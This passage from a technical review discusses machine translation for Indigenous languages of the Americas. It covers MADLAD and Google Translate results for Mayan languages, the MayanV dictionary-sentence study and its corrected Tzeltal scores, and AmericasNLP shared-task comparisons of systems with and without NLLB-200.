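Kudugunta and colleagues could test 204 languages, of which only K'iche' and Yucatec Maya are Mayan. The table compares chrF scores for the 10.7-billion-parameter MADLAD model and Google's 2022 research system on the same in-house test set, with all translation to or from English. Kedah Malay is a variety from north-western Malaysia that is close to standard Malay.

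| Language | MADLAD text, characters | Into the language: MADLAD | Into the language: 2022 system | Out of the language: MADLAD | Out of the language: 2022 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K'iche' | 6.4 million | 14.2 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Yucatec Maya | 17.2 million | 19.5 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 40.7 |
| Quechua | 12.4 million | 22.4 | 33.1 | 28.2 | 32.5 |
| Aymara | 13.1 million | 21.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
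| Guarani | 20.8 million | 31.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| Kedah Malay | 7.5 million | 67.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 | 67.9 |

MADLAD's K'iche' is close to useless, with a BLEU of 1.4 and a chrF of 14. Unrelated sentences in the same alphabet share many letters and pairs of letters, so few words can be correct at that chrF. Translation out of Yucatec Maya was better, with a BLEU of 9.7, and might give a reader the topic of a text but not its details.

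The amount of monolingual text alone cannot explain the K'iche' result, because Kedah Malay had only slightly more and scored 67.6. The model was trained on large amounts of standard Malay and Indonesian, including millions of translations, and standard Malay output probably scores well as Kedah Malay even if the model has learned nothing specific to the variety. The collection also includes relatives of K'iche', the largest being Yucatec Maya, but none has parallel text in MADLAD, so the model had no Mayan language it could already translate to draw on. Spanish loanwords and biblical names were probably the main overlap between K'iche' and languages the model could translate.

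The amount of training text still matters, however. Google's 2022 system did considerably better on both Mayan languages, and Kudugunta and colleagues attribute its general lead to repeated rounds of back-translation and a much larger in-house text collection. Guarani, which had about 200,000 sentence pairs in MADLAD's training data, was the only Indigenous language in the table on which the MADLAD model nearly matched the 2022 system in both directions.

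A narrow collection of text causes a further problem, which a larger model would not fix. A model can learn the contexts of a word only if the word occurs in the text. The Bible often mentions sheep, kings and vineyards but never vaccines, mobile phones or bus stations, so the model has to invent words for these, borrow them from Spanish or use biblical words instead. A narrow collection might also help, because the same scripture exists in well over a hundred of MADLAD's languages, and the word for "king" therefore appears near similar words in all of them. Kudugunta and colleagues did not test whether this helps. Lou and colleagues later tested how far religious text helps with everyday sentences.

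With so little text, a model might also memorise passages instead of learning the language. MADLAD's engineers limited training to ten passes over any one language's text and checked whether the 3-billion-parameter model would reproduce passages word for word. The model seemed more prone to this in some smaller languages, but the team found no strong correlation between memorisation and the amount of text.

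### Google Translate adds Indigenous languages

Google brought the method to the public in May 2022, when Translate added 24 languages, the first it had learned from monolingual text. Andina's *Google Translate adds 24 new languages, including Quechua and Aymara* (2022) reported that more than 300 million people speak these languages, which also include Guarani. For the public service, engineers fine-tuned the large research model on 30 languages and compressed it into a smaller one.

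No Mayan language was among the 24, and the reason is not clear from the test scores. The 2022 research system translated out of Yucatec Maya better than out of Quechua, Aymara or Guarani. Its scores for translating into the four languages were within three points of each other, though scores into different languages are only roughly comparable. The system was clearly weaker on K'iche'.

A shortage of speakers to consult may be part of the explanation. Caswell and Bapna write that only native speakers could judge whether a translator of the current quality would be valuable to their community. They worked with more than 100 speakers, who helped filter out text in the wrong language, convert between scripts, evaluate translations, and choose each language's name and writing system. Their acknowledgements list contributors for Quechua, Aymara and Guarani but none for any Mayan language. Someone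 must have translated the K'iche' and Yucatec test sentences, but that doesn't mean a speaker advised on whether to launch.

Google had no human translations to compare with for most languages in the research system, so it measured quality by translating a sentence into the language and back, then comparing the result with the original. Caswell and Bapna report that several hundred languages reached high quality by this measure. The measure is doubtful because it can miss consistent errors. If a model always swaps the words for "left" and "right", the second translation undoes the mistake and the result matches the original, even though the translation in between is wrong. Caswell and Bapna also warn that translations in the new languages lag far behind those in well-served ones.

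Google Translate's next expansion was much larger, adding 110 languages in June 2024. Together they have about 614 million speakers, according to Caswell's *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (2024). The expansion brought the total to 243 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google uses AI to bring 110 new languages to Translate* (2024). Caswell's announcement mentions Q'eqchi' but not Mam or Yucatec Maya, which were reportedly added at the same time. K'iche' is not among the reported additions.

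Google used PaLM 2, a large language model, for this expansion. Caswell says the model learns closely related languages more efficiently, such as Awadhi and Marwadi, which are close to Hindi, and creoles based on French. Each of these languages has a relative with abundant text, as Kedah Malay does in MADLAD. Mam and Q'eqchi' have no such relative, so their speakers had less to gain from this ability.

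### Whose Q'eqchi'?

Many languages have no single standard form, and Caswell explains that Google prioritizes the most commonly used variety. The result can be a mixture of varieties. Google's Romani, for example, is closest to Southern Vlax, a variety common online, with elements of Northern Vlax and Balkan Romani.

Google did not specify in its announcement which variety of Q'eqchi' it chose. Lou and colleagues distinguish western from eastern dialects, and a standard dialect from a lowland one. If Google based its choice on the text available online, as it did for Romani, translators of the Bible and of Jehovah's Witnesses literature probably influenced it more than any group of speakers did. The resulting Q'eqchi' may still be good, since these translators are often skilled and want ordinary people to understand them. But they made their language choices for religious readers, and the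 Guatemalan Academy of Mayan Languages may not share them.

Speakers also lost one way of correcting the results. In March 2024, Google explained on its help pages that it had turned off Contribute, a Google Translate feature that let volunteers suggest translations, because the service had improved so much. Users can still send feedback on a translation they think is wrong. Google's reasoning may hold for French or Hindi, but Q'eqchi' was added three months later and had no record of improvement. Volunteers helped with some of the new languages, most of all with Afar, spoken in Djibouti, Eritrea and Ethiopia, but Google did not report in the announcement who, if anyone, helped with Q'eqchi'.

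It also gives no quality scores for any of the 110 languages. People who read Q'eqchi' can quickly see whether a translation makes sense, but a Spanish-speaking clerk who uses the service to write to them cannot, and may assume the output is reliable because Google lists the language. An independent test would help the clerk decide whether to trust the output or call an interpreter. For Q'eqchi' and Mam, testers could use the example sentences, with Spanish translations, that Lou and colleagues extracted from the Academy's dictionaries. They would have to allow for the possibility that Google has already trained on the dictionaries, which are online.

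## A 2024 experiment on everyday Mayan speech: MayanV

Nearly all the Mayan text in Google's collection is religious, so it may not prepare a model well for ordinary sentences. To test this, Lou and three colleagues at the University of Alicante in Spain built MayanV, a collection of short sentences in 15 Mayan languages with Spanish translations. They compared models trained on some of these sentences with models trained only on other sources, chiefly religious ones. They concluded that the other sources "do not seem to improve translation performance" on everyday language. If so, a developer who adds more scripture to a Mayan model's training data is wasting effort. Their results support a weaker conclusion, partly because the most striking score in the first version of the paper has since dropped from 70 to 9.4.

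### From dictionary entries to sentence pairs

Fourteen of the 15 collections come from vocabularies that the Guatemalan Academy of Mayan Languages published between 2001 and 2020. The other comes from linguist Gilles Polian's 2018 dictionary of several dialects of Tzeltal, a language of Chiapas. Each entry gives a Mayan word, its Spanish equivalent, and at least one example sentence with a Spanish translation. Lou and colleagues wanted only the example sentences.

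All the dictionaries except the Tzeltal one existed only as dense PDFs. The team used a program that reads the position and typeface of each character. A bold character at the left edge or a line in the margin marked the start of an entry. Within an entry, Mayan and Spanish usually had different typefaces, so a change of typeface separated a sentence from its translation. The team often had to sort entries with several examples by hand, because the program could pair a Mayan sentence with its neighbour's translation.

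Some errors probably remain. In the paper's example Q'eqchi' entry, the dictionary has *rib' naab'al* as two words, while the extracted sentence has *rib'naab'al* as one. This may be a typesetting error, but a missing space in a test sentence would make a correct translation look partly wrong.

The collection has 46,713 sentence pairs, from 1,343 in Achi to 11,138 in Tzeltal. Most languages have between 1,500 and 4,000. The Mayan sentences average only five words. Lou and colleagues describe the language as informal and familial, and consider it close to what most speakers use every day. However, lexicographers usually write such examples to illustrate a word, so the sentences are closer to everyday speech than psalms are, but they don't record what people actually said.

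The team published the data in March 2024. It placed its packaging of the data in the public domain and said it did not own the underlying text.

### Comparing the Spanish

Lou and colleagues first checked whether the Spanish half of their data differs from the Spanish on jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. They used Varilex, a project that records the different words Spanish speakers use for the same thing. For "earthquake", its list includes *temblor*, *terremoto*, *seísmo* and *sacudida*. For each text, the team counted how often each synonym occurred, which gives one list of numbers per concept. They then measured how far apart two lists are by the cosine distance:

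distance(s, t) = 1 − (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

Here s · t is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in s. Suppose one text has *temblor* three times and *terremoto* once, and another has the reverse. Then s · t = 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, ‖s‖ and ‖t‖ are both √10, and the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The distance is 0 when two texts use the synonyms in the same proportions and 1 when they have no synonym in common. The final figure is the average distance over all the concepts that occur in both texts.

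Only five of the languages had a jw.org text to compare. The last two columns below summarise the distances between the Spanish text in each language's MayanV collection and the Spanish text in the other 14.

| Language | Concepts shared with jw.org | Distance to jw.org Spanish | Average distance to the other collections | Largest distance to another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 28 | 0.428 | 0.24 | 0.304 |
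| Mam | 23 | 0.402 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Tzeltal | 38 | 0.387 | 0.29 | 0.364 |
| K'iche' | 24 | 0.325 | 0.23 | 0.281 |
| Poqomchi' | 12 | 0.313 | 0.20 | 0.274 |

These figures rest on very few concepts, and Lou and colleagues warn that some may mean little. A single concept can greatly change an average over 12. But the pattern is consistent, since for all five languages the Spanish text is further from jw.org than from any other MayanV collection. Small samples inflate the distances, because the list for a concept that occurs only once in a text has a single non-zero number. That effect should be stronger between two small dictionaries than between a dictionary and the much larger jw.org text, so it can't explain the gap.

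The comparison covers only the Spanish text, so it doesn't show whether the Mayan text on jw.org is too formal. A translator could render standard Spanish into ordinary Q'eqchi'. Even in Spanish, the choice between *temblor* and *terremoto* depends at least as much on the speaker's country as on how formal the occasion is. A Guatemalan member of the team did judge that the Spanish in MayanV reflects how rural people in the country speak, in more than its vocabulary. The distances show that MayanV contains Spanish words that are unfamiliar to a model trained on jw.org.

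### How the translation test worked

The translation experiment tested the Mayan text more directly. Lou and colleagues trained baseline models on parallel text from the Bible, jw.org and Mozilla's software. They trained a second set of models on the same text plus the MayanV sentences not reserved for testing or development. Every model then translated the same 1,000 MayanV test sentences per language.

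Some models learned Spanish and a single Mayan language, while others learned all the languages at once. Each model translated in both directions and had about 94 million parameters, compared with 10.7 billion in Google's largest MADLAD model. Training stopped when the BLEU score on the development sentences had not improved for 20 checks in a row. Those sentences came from MayanV, so even the baselines used some everyday text to decide when to stop training.

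MayanV added about 19,000 pairs of dictionary sentences to the roughly 1.18 million from older sources, an increase of 1.6%, although the team then repeated the sentences of the smaller languages. The table shows the BLEU scores of the models trained on all the languages together. The Tzeltal row uses the corrected figures, and its training count is the 11,138 sentences minus the 2,000 held back.

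| Language | MayanV sentences in training | Other sentence pairs | Into Spanish: baseline | Into Spanish: with MayanV | Into the language: baseline | Into the language: with MayanV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzeltal | 9,138 | 120,430 | 1.8 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Q'eqchi' | 2,133 | 117,722 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 18.8 |
| Tektitek | 2,022 | 0 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Poqomam | 1,583 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
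| Mam | 1,093 | 131,850 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Q'anjob'al | 1,014 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| K'iche' | 632 | 91,949 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| Tz'utujil | 519 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Ixil | 325 | 1,955 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Chuj | 299 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Poqomchi' | 0 | 11,330 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Achi | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sipakapense | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
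| Awakatek | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Itza' | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The baselines failed almost completely. After training on more than 130,000 translation pairs, mostly from jw.org, the model scored 1.1 when translating everyday Mam into Spanish. Adding MayanV to the training data raised nearly every score, often to several times the baseline.

The improved models still translate poorly. BLEU heavily penalizes errors in sentences this short, because a wrong third word in a five-word sentence leaves no correct run of three or four words. But the chrF scores are also low. For translation into Spanish, they ranged from 14.8 for Itza' and Awakatek to 32.6 for Q'eqchi' with MayanV, compared with 10 to 21 for the baselines. The highest chrF score in either direction was 42.9, for translation into Q'eqchi'. Lou and colleagues warn that imprecise output could endanger the health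 and safety of people who rely on it.

Among models whose training data included MayanV, the model for all the languages beat the single-language model in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were translations from Ixil and Tzeltal into Spanish. Lou and colleagues mention only Ixil, because Tzeltal became an exception when they corrected its scores.

### The Tzeltal score

In the first version of the paper, Lou and colleagues used their standout result, Tzeltal, to argue that everyday text matters far more than religious text. Tzeltal and Mam had almost the same amount of jw.org text, with 120,430 and 124,051 sentence pairs respectively, and Mam also had the New Testament. Yet Tzeltal scored 70 into Spanish, while Mam scored 6.5. The team attributed the difference to the number of MayanV sentences in training, which was 17,000 for Tzeltal and 1,093 for Mam. They suggested that a model with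 more examples could generalise more broadly, "even in the face of different registers".

The conference's archive now lists a second version of the paper by Lou and colleagues, with these changes to Tzeltal:

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Tzeltal sentences in MayanV | 19,846 | 11,138 |
| BLEU into Spanish, model for Tzeltal alone | 68.1 | 10.6 |
| BLEU into Spanish, model for all the languages | 70 | 9.4 |
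| BLEU into Tzeltal, model for Tzeltal alone | 58.0 | 6.9 |
| BLEU into Tzeltal, model for all the languages | 64.1 | 9.4 |

A BLEU score of 70 means that most of the output matches the reference word for word. A small model trained on 17,000 short sentences of the right kind would not normally come near that on new sentences, so the most likely explanation is that many of the test sentences were also in its training data. Polian's dictionary covers several dialects and may print the same example under more than one form of a word, which could easily lead to such overlap. The corrected version has 8,708 fewer sentences, a cut of 44%, and the score fell by about 60 points, as one would expect if the team had removed repeats. Lou and colleagues do not explain the change, so this remains a guess.

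The correction also looks unfinished. The paper's training data table still lists 17,000 Tzeltal sentences. The scores of the other 14 languages are the same to the decimal in both versions, although a model trained on thousands fewer Tzeltal sentences should translate the others slightly differently. The team probably did not rerun the whole experiment. The published data may not have changed either. The *mayanv* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces a description of the dataset with the old figure of 19,846. Anyone who trains on the Tzeltal file should look for repeated sentences before splitting it into training and test sets.

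With the corrected figures, the comparison with Mam is much weaker evidence. Tzeltal has about eight times as many MayanV training sentences as Mam and scores higher on BLEU into Spanish (9.4 against 6.5), but their chrF scores are almost the same (28.0 and 28.1). Q'eqchi' scores higher than Tzeltal on both measures with less than a quarter of Tzeltal's training sentences. Lou and colleagues still attribute Tzeltal's lead over Mam to its larger MayanV collection, but they no longer say that it "greatly" outperforms Mam and have dropped the remark about generalising across registers.

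With Tzeltal excluded, languages with more MayanV text still tend to score higher. Those with 1,500 to 2,200 training sentences score 9.3 to 12.4 when translated into Spanish, and those with 300 to 1,100 score 4.2 to 7.8. The benefit seems to come mainly from the first one or two thousand sentences. Only Tzeltal has more, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of 10,000 sentences.

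### Adapting NLLB-200

Lou and colleagues also adapted Meta's NLLB-200. They added the Mayan languages it lacks, then fine-tuned a compressed version with 600 million parameters separately for five languages, with and without MayanV. The scores below are for models whose training data included MayanV, and both columns in each direction show models for a single language.

| Language | Into Spanish: from scratch | Into Spanish: NLLB-200 | Into the language: from scratch | Into the language: NLLB-200 |
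|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ixil | 8.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Q'eqchi' | 7.2 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Mam | 3.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| K'iche' | 2.9 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Tzeltal | 10.6 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

Lou and colleagues write that NLLB-200 beat the models trained from scratch in almost all instances, with Q'eqchi' as the notable exception. On BLEU, it scored higher in only six of the ten comparisons (five in the paper's first version). Four of the six were into Spanish, which it could already write well, and one of those four was from Q'eqchi'. On chrF, it scored higher in eight, falling short only on Ixil in both directions. Their statement therefore fits the chrF scores, which are in an appendix, better than the BLEU scores they were discussing.

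For a developer, a more useful comparison is between the fine-tuned NLLB-200 and the small model trained on all the Mayan languages together. The small model has less than a sixth of the parameters, but it beat NLLB-200 in eight of ten comparisons on BLEU and seven on chrF. For translation into Q'eqchi', it scored 18.8 against 5.4. The comparison was uneven because Lou and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB-200 on one language at a time. They suggest fine-tuning it, or MADLAD-400, on the whole family as future work. Until someone does that, their results show that training on related languages can help more than using a larger model, but not that NLLB-200 is a poor starting point.

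### Register, length or dictionary style?

The main objection to Lou and colleagues' conclusion is that the gains may simply reflect the fact that MayanV supplied both the training and test sentences, since models usually do better on test sentences that resemble their training sentences. They accept this but argue that the results also reflect a real difference between everyday language and the language of the Bible and jw.org. But register is only one of several ways in which MayanV differs from the older sources.

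The sentences also differ in length. Judging by the word counts in the paper, a MayanV sentence has about five Mayan words, a jw.org sentence between 12 and 15, and a Bible passage between 34 and 46. A model trained on very few five-word sentences may translate them badly whatever they are about. The spelling may differ too, since MayanV follows the Academy's standard, and a Bible translated before that standard existed would spell many of the same words differently. Dictionary examples also have features of their own, such as a simple sentence pattern reused with a new noun.

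The MayanV team made sure that test and development entries did not overlap, but they do not report checking for repeated or nearly identical sentences. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), a study of one variety of Nahuatl, a Mexican language outside the Mayan family, warns about this problem in its own small corpus. If researchers split such data at random, a model can score well by matching dictionary material without showing that it can translate sentences.

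*Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which covers a language of north-east India that is also short of text, has a better design than MayanV. The researchers checked that no English sentence in their test sets also occurred in the training data. A check for exact matches misses near-copies, so it would not have solved every problem with a dictionary. They also kept separate test sets of 499 Bible sentences and 500 professionally translated sentences from varied domains, which allows a comparison between Bible text and other domains that MayanV does not.

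The main omission in the Mayan experiment is that Lou and colleagues never tested their baselines on sentences from jw.org or the Bible. If the Mam baseline had scored 25 on new jw.org sentences and 1.1 on MayanV, the drop would be strong evidence of a gap between the two kinds of text. Similarly low scores on both would mean the model was bad at Mam in general. The published scores are compatible with either explanation.

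The tables contain some evidence that the team did not use. Several pairs of languages had nearly equal numbers of MayanV sentences in training but very different amounts of other text. Q'eqchi' and Tektitek each had about 2,000 MayanV sentences, but Q'eqchi' also had some 118,000 religious sentence pairs, while Tektitek had none. Q'eqchi' scored 12.4 into Spanish and Tektitek 10.5, so the religious text seems to have added less than two points. The benefit looks smaller still for Mam, which had almost 132,000 extra pairs but scored only 0.7 points higher than Q'anjob'al into Spanish and 4.2 points lower from Spanish.

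K'iche' and Tz'utujil show the opposite pattern. They had 632 and 519 MayanV sentences, but K'iche' also had 92,000 other sentence pairs. K'iche' scored higher in both directions, 7.8 to 4.3 and 10.1 to 3.2. It also gained least from MayanV when the team fine-tuned NLLB-200, scoring 5.2 into Spanish without MayanV and 5.7 with it. Comparisons between languages are only a rough guide because the test sentences differ, but these suggest that religious text helps some languages a good deal and others hardly at all.

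Poqomchi' is the most informative case because the model never trained on its MayanV sentences. The language's vocabulary was so small that all of them went into the test and development sets, and the only Poqomchi' training text was about 11,000 pairs from jw.org. When the team added MayanV sentences in the other languages, the model's score from Poqomchi' into Spanish still rose from 1.3 to 5.5. It must have learned something from the related languages' dictionaries that carried over to Poqomchi', perhaps the structure of short everyday sentences, or words that the languages share.

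The four languages with no training text gained much less from the same addition, and the best of them, Achi, reached 2.3. The jw.org text therefore probably helped Poqomchi' once everyday sentences from other languages were added. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the older resources do not improve translation. A few everyday sentences and a large amount of religious text appear to work better together than either does alone.

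Despite these objections, the experiment showed that models trained only on religious and software text could not translate the dictionary sentences, which are simple enough that any useful translator should manage them. Adding 1.6% more text, made up of everyday sentences, improved the models more than anything else the team tried. A couple of thousand such sentences are therefore a sensible first purchase for a community or laboratory with a limited budget. It is unknown how far the improvement extends beyond dictionary examples, to a text message or a conversation at a clinic, and testing this would require sentences from such settings. No speaker of any of the languages judged the output.

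### Ch'ol, Yucatec and later work

The experiment did not measure translation quality for Yucatec Maya, the language with the most training text, or for Ch'ol, because neither had any test sentences. Rangel and Kobayashi worked on these two languages in *Advancing NMT for Indigenous Languages*, also from 2024. They compiled 28,135 sentence pairs and used them to fine-tune language models already trained on Spanish. Their best chrF++ score was 50, higher than any chrF score in the corrected MayanV results.

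The two studies can't be ranked on these scores because the measures differ slightly, the languages and test sentences differ entirely, and a test set drawn from the same collection as the training data is easier than one from elsewhere. Rangel and Kobayashi's result does fit with Lou and colleagues' experience that a moderate amount of suitable text can help a lot. Rangel and Kobayashi had less than a tenth of the Yucatec and Ch'ol pairs that the Alicante team took from jw.org, yet their models produced a good part of the right words.

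Large projects still depend on the religious sources. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes Meta's system for matching sentences across languages. The system's training data includes Bible translations in more than 1,500 languages and jw.org text in 700. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on the translation system Meta built alongside it, reports that the Bible is the only parallel text for many of its languages, and some have none.

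MayanV has attracted little visible attention. When Ecosyste.ms last indexed the dataset, six people had bookmarked it and one had made a copy to work on. Two of its four authors have continued the work on a larger scale. *AI-TraLow* (Oliver, Melero and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-year Spanish project, begun in September 2025, that plans to build translation models for some of the Mayan languages. The team has scanned 29 Mayan dictionaries, and the project covers 23 languages, including Kaqchikel, for which the 2024 experiment had no test.

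The new dictionaries will supply more sentences of the kind that helped in 2024, but they carry the same risk of repeated examples. The project is also having Meta's FLORES+ test sentences translated into K'iche', Kaqchikel, Q'eqchi' and Mam. These sentences are much longer than dictionary examples, so a model could do well on MayanV and fail on FLORES+, or the reverse. Oliver and colleagues plan to have people evaluate the best models before releasing them.

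## The AmericasNLP competitions: does earlier inclusion help a language?

The Mayan languages have no translation test that many teams have used year after year, but ten other Indigenous languages of the Americas have had one since 2021. It comes from the competitions, called shared tasks, at AmericasNLP, an annual workshop on language technology. Meta included only three of the ten languages, Aymara, Guarani and Quechua, in NLLB-200 in 2022. Comparing these three with the other seven gives a rough idea of what a language gains when a very large model covers it.

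### How the competition works

*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2021 Shared Task on Open Machine Translation* (Mager, Oncevay and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, in which eight teams translated from Spanish into Asháninka, Aymara, Bribri, Guarani, Nahuatl, Otomí, Quechua, Rarámuri, Shipibo-Konibo and Wixarika. The organisers supplied training text, from 3,883 sentence pairs for Asháninka to 125,008 for Quechua, and teams could add any other text they found. Translators put the same set of about 1,000 Spanish sentences into every language for the test. The sentences come from XNLI, a collection for testing whether software can reason about text.

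The organisers rank systems by their average score across all the languages, using chrF before 2024 and chrF++ since then. A team scores zero for any language it skips.

The 2021 baseline was a small model trained only on the supplied text. A team from the University of Copenhagen beat it on eight of the ten languages with a program that did not use the Spanish text and produced random strings with the letter patterns of the target language. This program scored 21.2 on chrF for Asháninka and 10.1 for Otomí, so a score in the low teens is no evidence of translation.

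The 2023 competition added Chatino, from the Mexican state of Oaxaca, with test sentences from press releases of Mexico's Supreme Court. Two professional translators who are native Chatino speakers translated these together and asked lawyers about the harder terms. In 2025 the organisers added Awajun, from Peru, and Wayuunaiki, from Colombia and Venezuela, as well as translation from the Indigenous languages into Spanish.

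No edition of the translation task has included a Mayan language, but Yucatec Maya has appeared in other tasks. In 2024 and 2025, teams had to change a sentence's grammar, such as its tense, to make exercises for learners. The best accuracy for Yucatec Maya rose from 53.6% to 63.9% between those years. In 2026 the organisers replaced translation with image captioning, and Yucatec Maya was one of the five languages.

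### The 2025 results

In *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation*, De Gibert, Pugh and colleagues (2025) report that almost nobody beat the baseline. By then the baseline was a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200, based on the University of Sheffield's winning recipe from 2023. The organisers added symbols for the languages that NLLB-200 lacked and trained on all 13 languages at once, with a separate model for each direction. The table gives the baseline's chrF++ scores. The training pairs exclude back-translated ones.

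| Language | In NLLB-200 | Training pairs | Into the language | Into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | yes | 131,477 | 31.9 | 37.2 |
| Guarani | yes | 68,218 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Aymara | yes | 30,862 | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Wayuunaiki | no | 59,715 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | no | 31,313 | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Awajun | no | 21,964 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| Nahuatl | no | 18,638 | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Rarámuri | no | 16,974 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
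| Otomí | no | 13,901 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Wixarika | no | 11,619 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Bribri | no | 7,508 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Asháninka | no | 3,883 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Chatino | no | 2,603 | 36.5 | 35.8 |

Only a team from George Mason University beat any of these scores. It did so when translating into Quechua and from Rarámuri into Spanish, by less than a point each. The team had fine-tuned a larger NLLB-200, with 3.3 billion parameters, on one language at a time. De Gibert and colleagues take the baseline's lead as a sign that training on all the languages together is important. Lou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Mayan models.

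The George Mason team also tested a general language model, GPT-4o-mini. They gave it the NLLB-200 draft, dictionary translations of each word, two sample translations and a whole grammar book, and asked it to improve the draft. For translation into Spanish, this raised the score for 11 of the 13 languages, by 0.9 points on average, but ruined the Chatino output. For translation into the Indigenous languages, the average score fell from 22.0 to 18.8, and Awajun dropped from 35.1 to 16.7. GPT-4o-mini writes good Spanish, so it could improve a Spanish draft, but it had little Awajun data to use. Guarani, which has a larger presence online, was an exception and rose from 25.0 to 30.0.

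*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spanish-Indigenous Language Machine Translation at AmericasNLP 2025* (Yahan and Islam, 2025) compares models fine-tuned on the same data. A 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 beat Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, in both directions for all 11 languages, except into Guarani. Translating the development sentences into Quechua, NLLB-200 scored 40.0 and Llama 3.1 scored 13.7. For languages with little text, a small model built for translation was the better starting point in 2025. However, the general models in these tests were also small, and results from 2026 look different.

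### Languages inside and outside NLLB-200

Ten of the 13 languages share the XNLI test sentences, so they allow the fairest comparison. When translating from Spanish into these languages, the 2025 baseline averages 32.9 chrF++ for the three that NLLB-200 already covered and 22.2 for the other seven. When translating into Spanish, it averages 36.2 and 27.9. The scores into Spanish are easier to compare because the reference sentences are identical, whereas the same chrF++ score may not reflect the same translation quality in Otomí as in Quechua.

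Much of this gap existed before NLLB-200. The University of Helsinki's winning 2021 system averaged 32.1 on chrF for the three languages and 23.6 for the seven, a gap of 8.5 points. By 2023, after teams had started to use NLLB-200, the gap between the best scores was 12.9 points. Inclusion can account for at most about four points of the 2023 gap, and probably less, since teams also collected more text in those two years.

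The first two columns below give scores from Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2023), *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2023 Shared Task on Machine Translation*. The last two compare the strongest 2023 systems on chrF++, using scores from Ebrahimi, de Gibert and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2024 Shared Task on Machine Translation*. Sheffield fine-tuned NLLB-200, while Helsinki started from a model trained on Spanish and English.

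| Language | Winner in 2021, chrF | Best in 2023, chrF | Helsinki, without NLLB-200, chrF++ | Sheffield, with NLLB-200, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua (in NLLB-200) | 34.3 | 39.5 | 28.8 | 34.0 |
| Guarani (in NLLB-200) | 33.6 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Aymara (in NLLB-200) | 28.3 | 36.2 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 32.9 | 33.4 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Wixarika | 30.4 | 32.3 | 28.7 | 28.3 |
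| Nahuatl | 26.6 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Asháninka | 25.8 | 28.5 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| Rarámuri | 18.4 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Bribri | 16.5 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| Otomí | 14.7 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 12.9 |

The last two columns give the best evidence on inclusion because they compare two systems on the same language, which controls for its spelling and grammar. The system that started from NLLB-200 scored 5.2 points higher for Quechua and 2.5 higher for Aymara, but lower for Guarani. Its average advantage was 2.1 points for the three included languages and 0.1 for the other seven. Three languages are a small sample, and the two teams did not train on identical text. Helsinki also used the FLORES-200 sentences, which Meta had commissioned only for languages on its list, so inclusion may have helped Helsinki's scores too.

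Some languages outside NLLB-200 still benefited from it. Sheffield beat Helsinki by 7.2 points on Chatino, which had the least training text of any language, and by 2.1 on Bribri, which had improved the most since 2021. A model already trained on 200 languages seems to need fewer examples of a new one, but the other six languages outside NLLB-200 did not benefit.

The three covered languages have also attracted more work since. In 2024 a team from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gathered new Guarani and Quechua text, fine-tuned NLLB-200 on each language, and beat the previous best scores by 1.9 and 4.2 points. Of the other nine languages in that year's competition, only Chatino and Rarámuri improved, by less than half a point. The Barcelona team entered no other languages, so the difference may reflect which languages researchers choose as much as it reflects NLLB-200.

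### Data and spelling

The group with higher scores also has more training data. The three covered languages have between 31,000 and 131,000 sentence pairs, while six of the other seven have fewer than 19,000. The seventh, Shipibo-Konibo, has almost the same number as Aymara. Aymara scores 5.5 points higher than Shipibo-Konibo for translation into the language, but Shipibo-Konibo scores 12.2 points higher for translation into Spanish. Aymara, the covered language, therefore has no consistent advantage when the amount of data is nearly equal.

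The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Wayuunaiki has almost 60,000 pairs, partly from the Bible and the Colombian constitution, but its test comes mainly from *Journey to the Centre of the Earth*. Its scores are about 24 in both directions. Sheffield found that adding Bible text did not improve its own scores, so it left that text out. This agrees with the results for everyday Mayan sentences.

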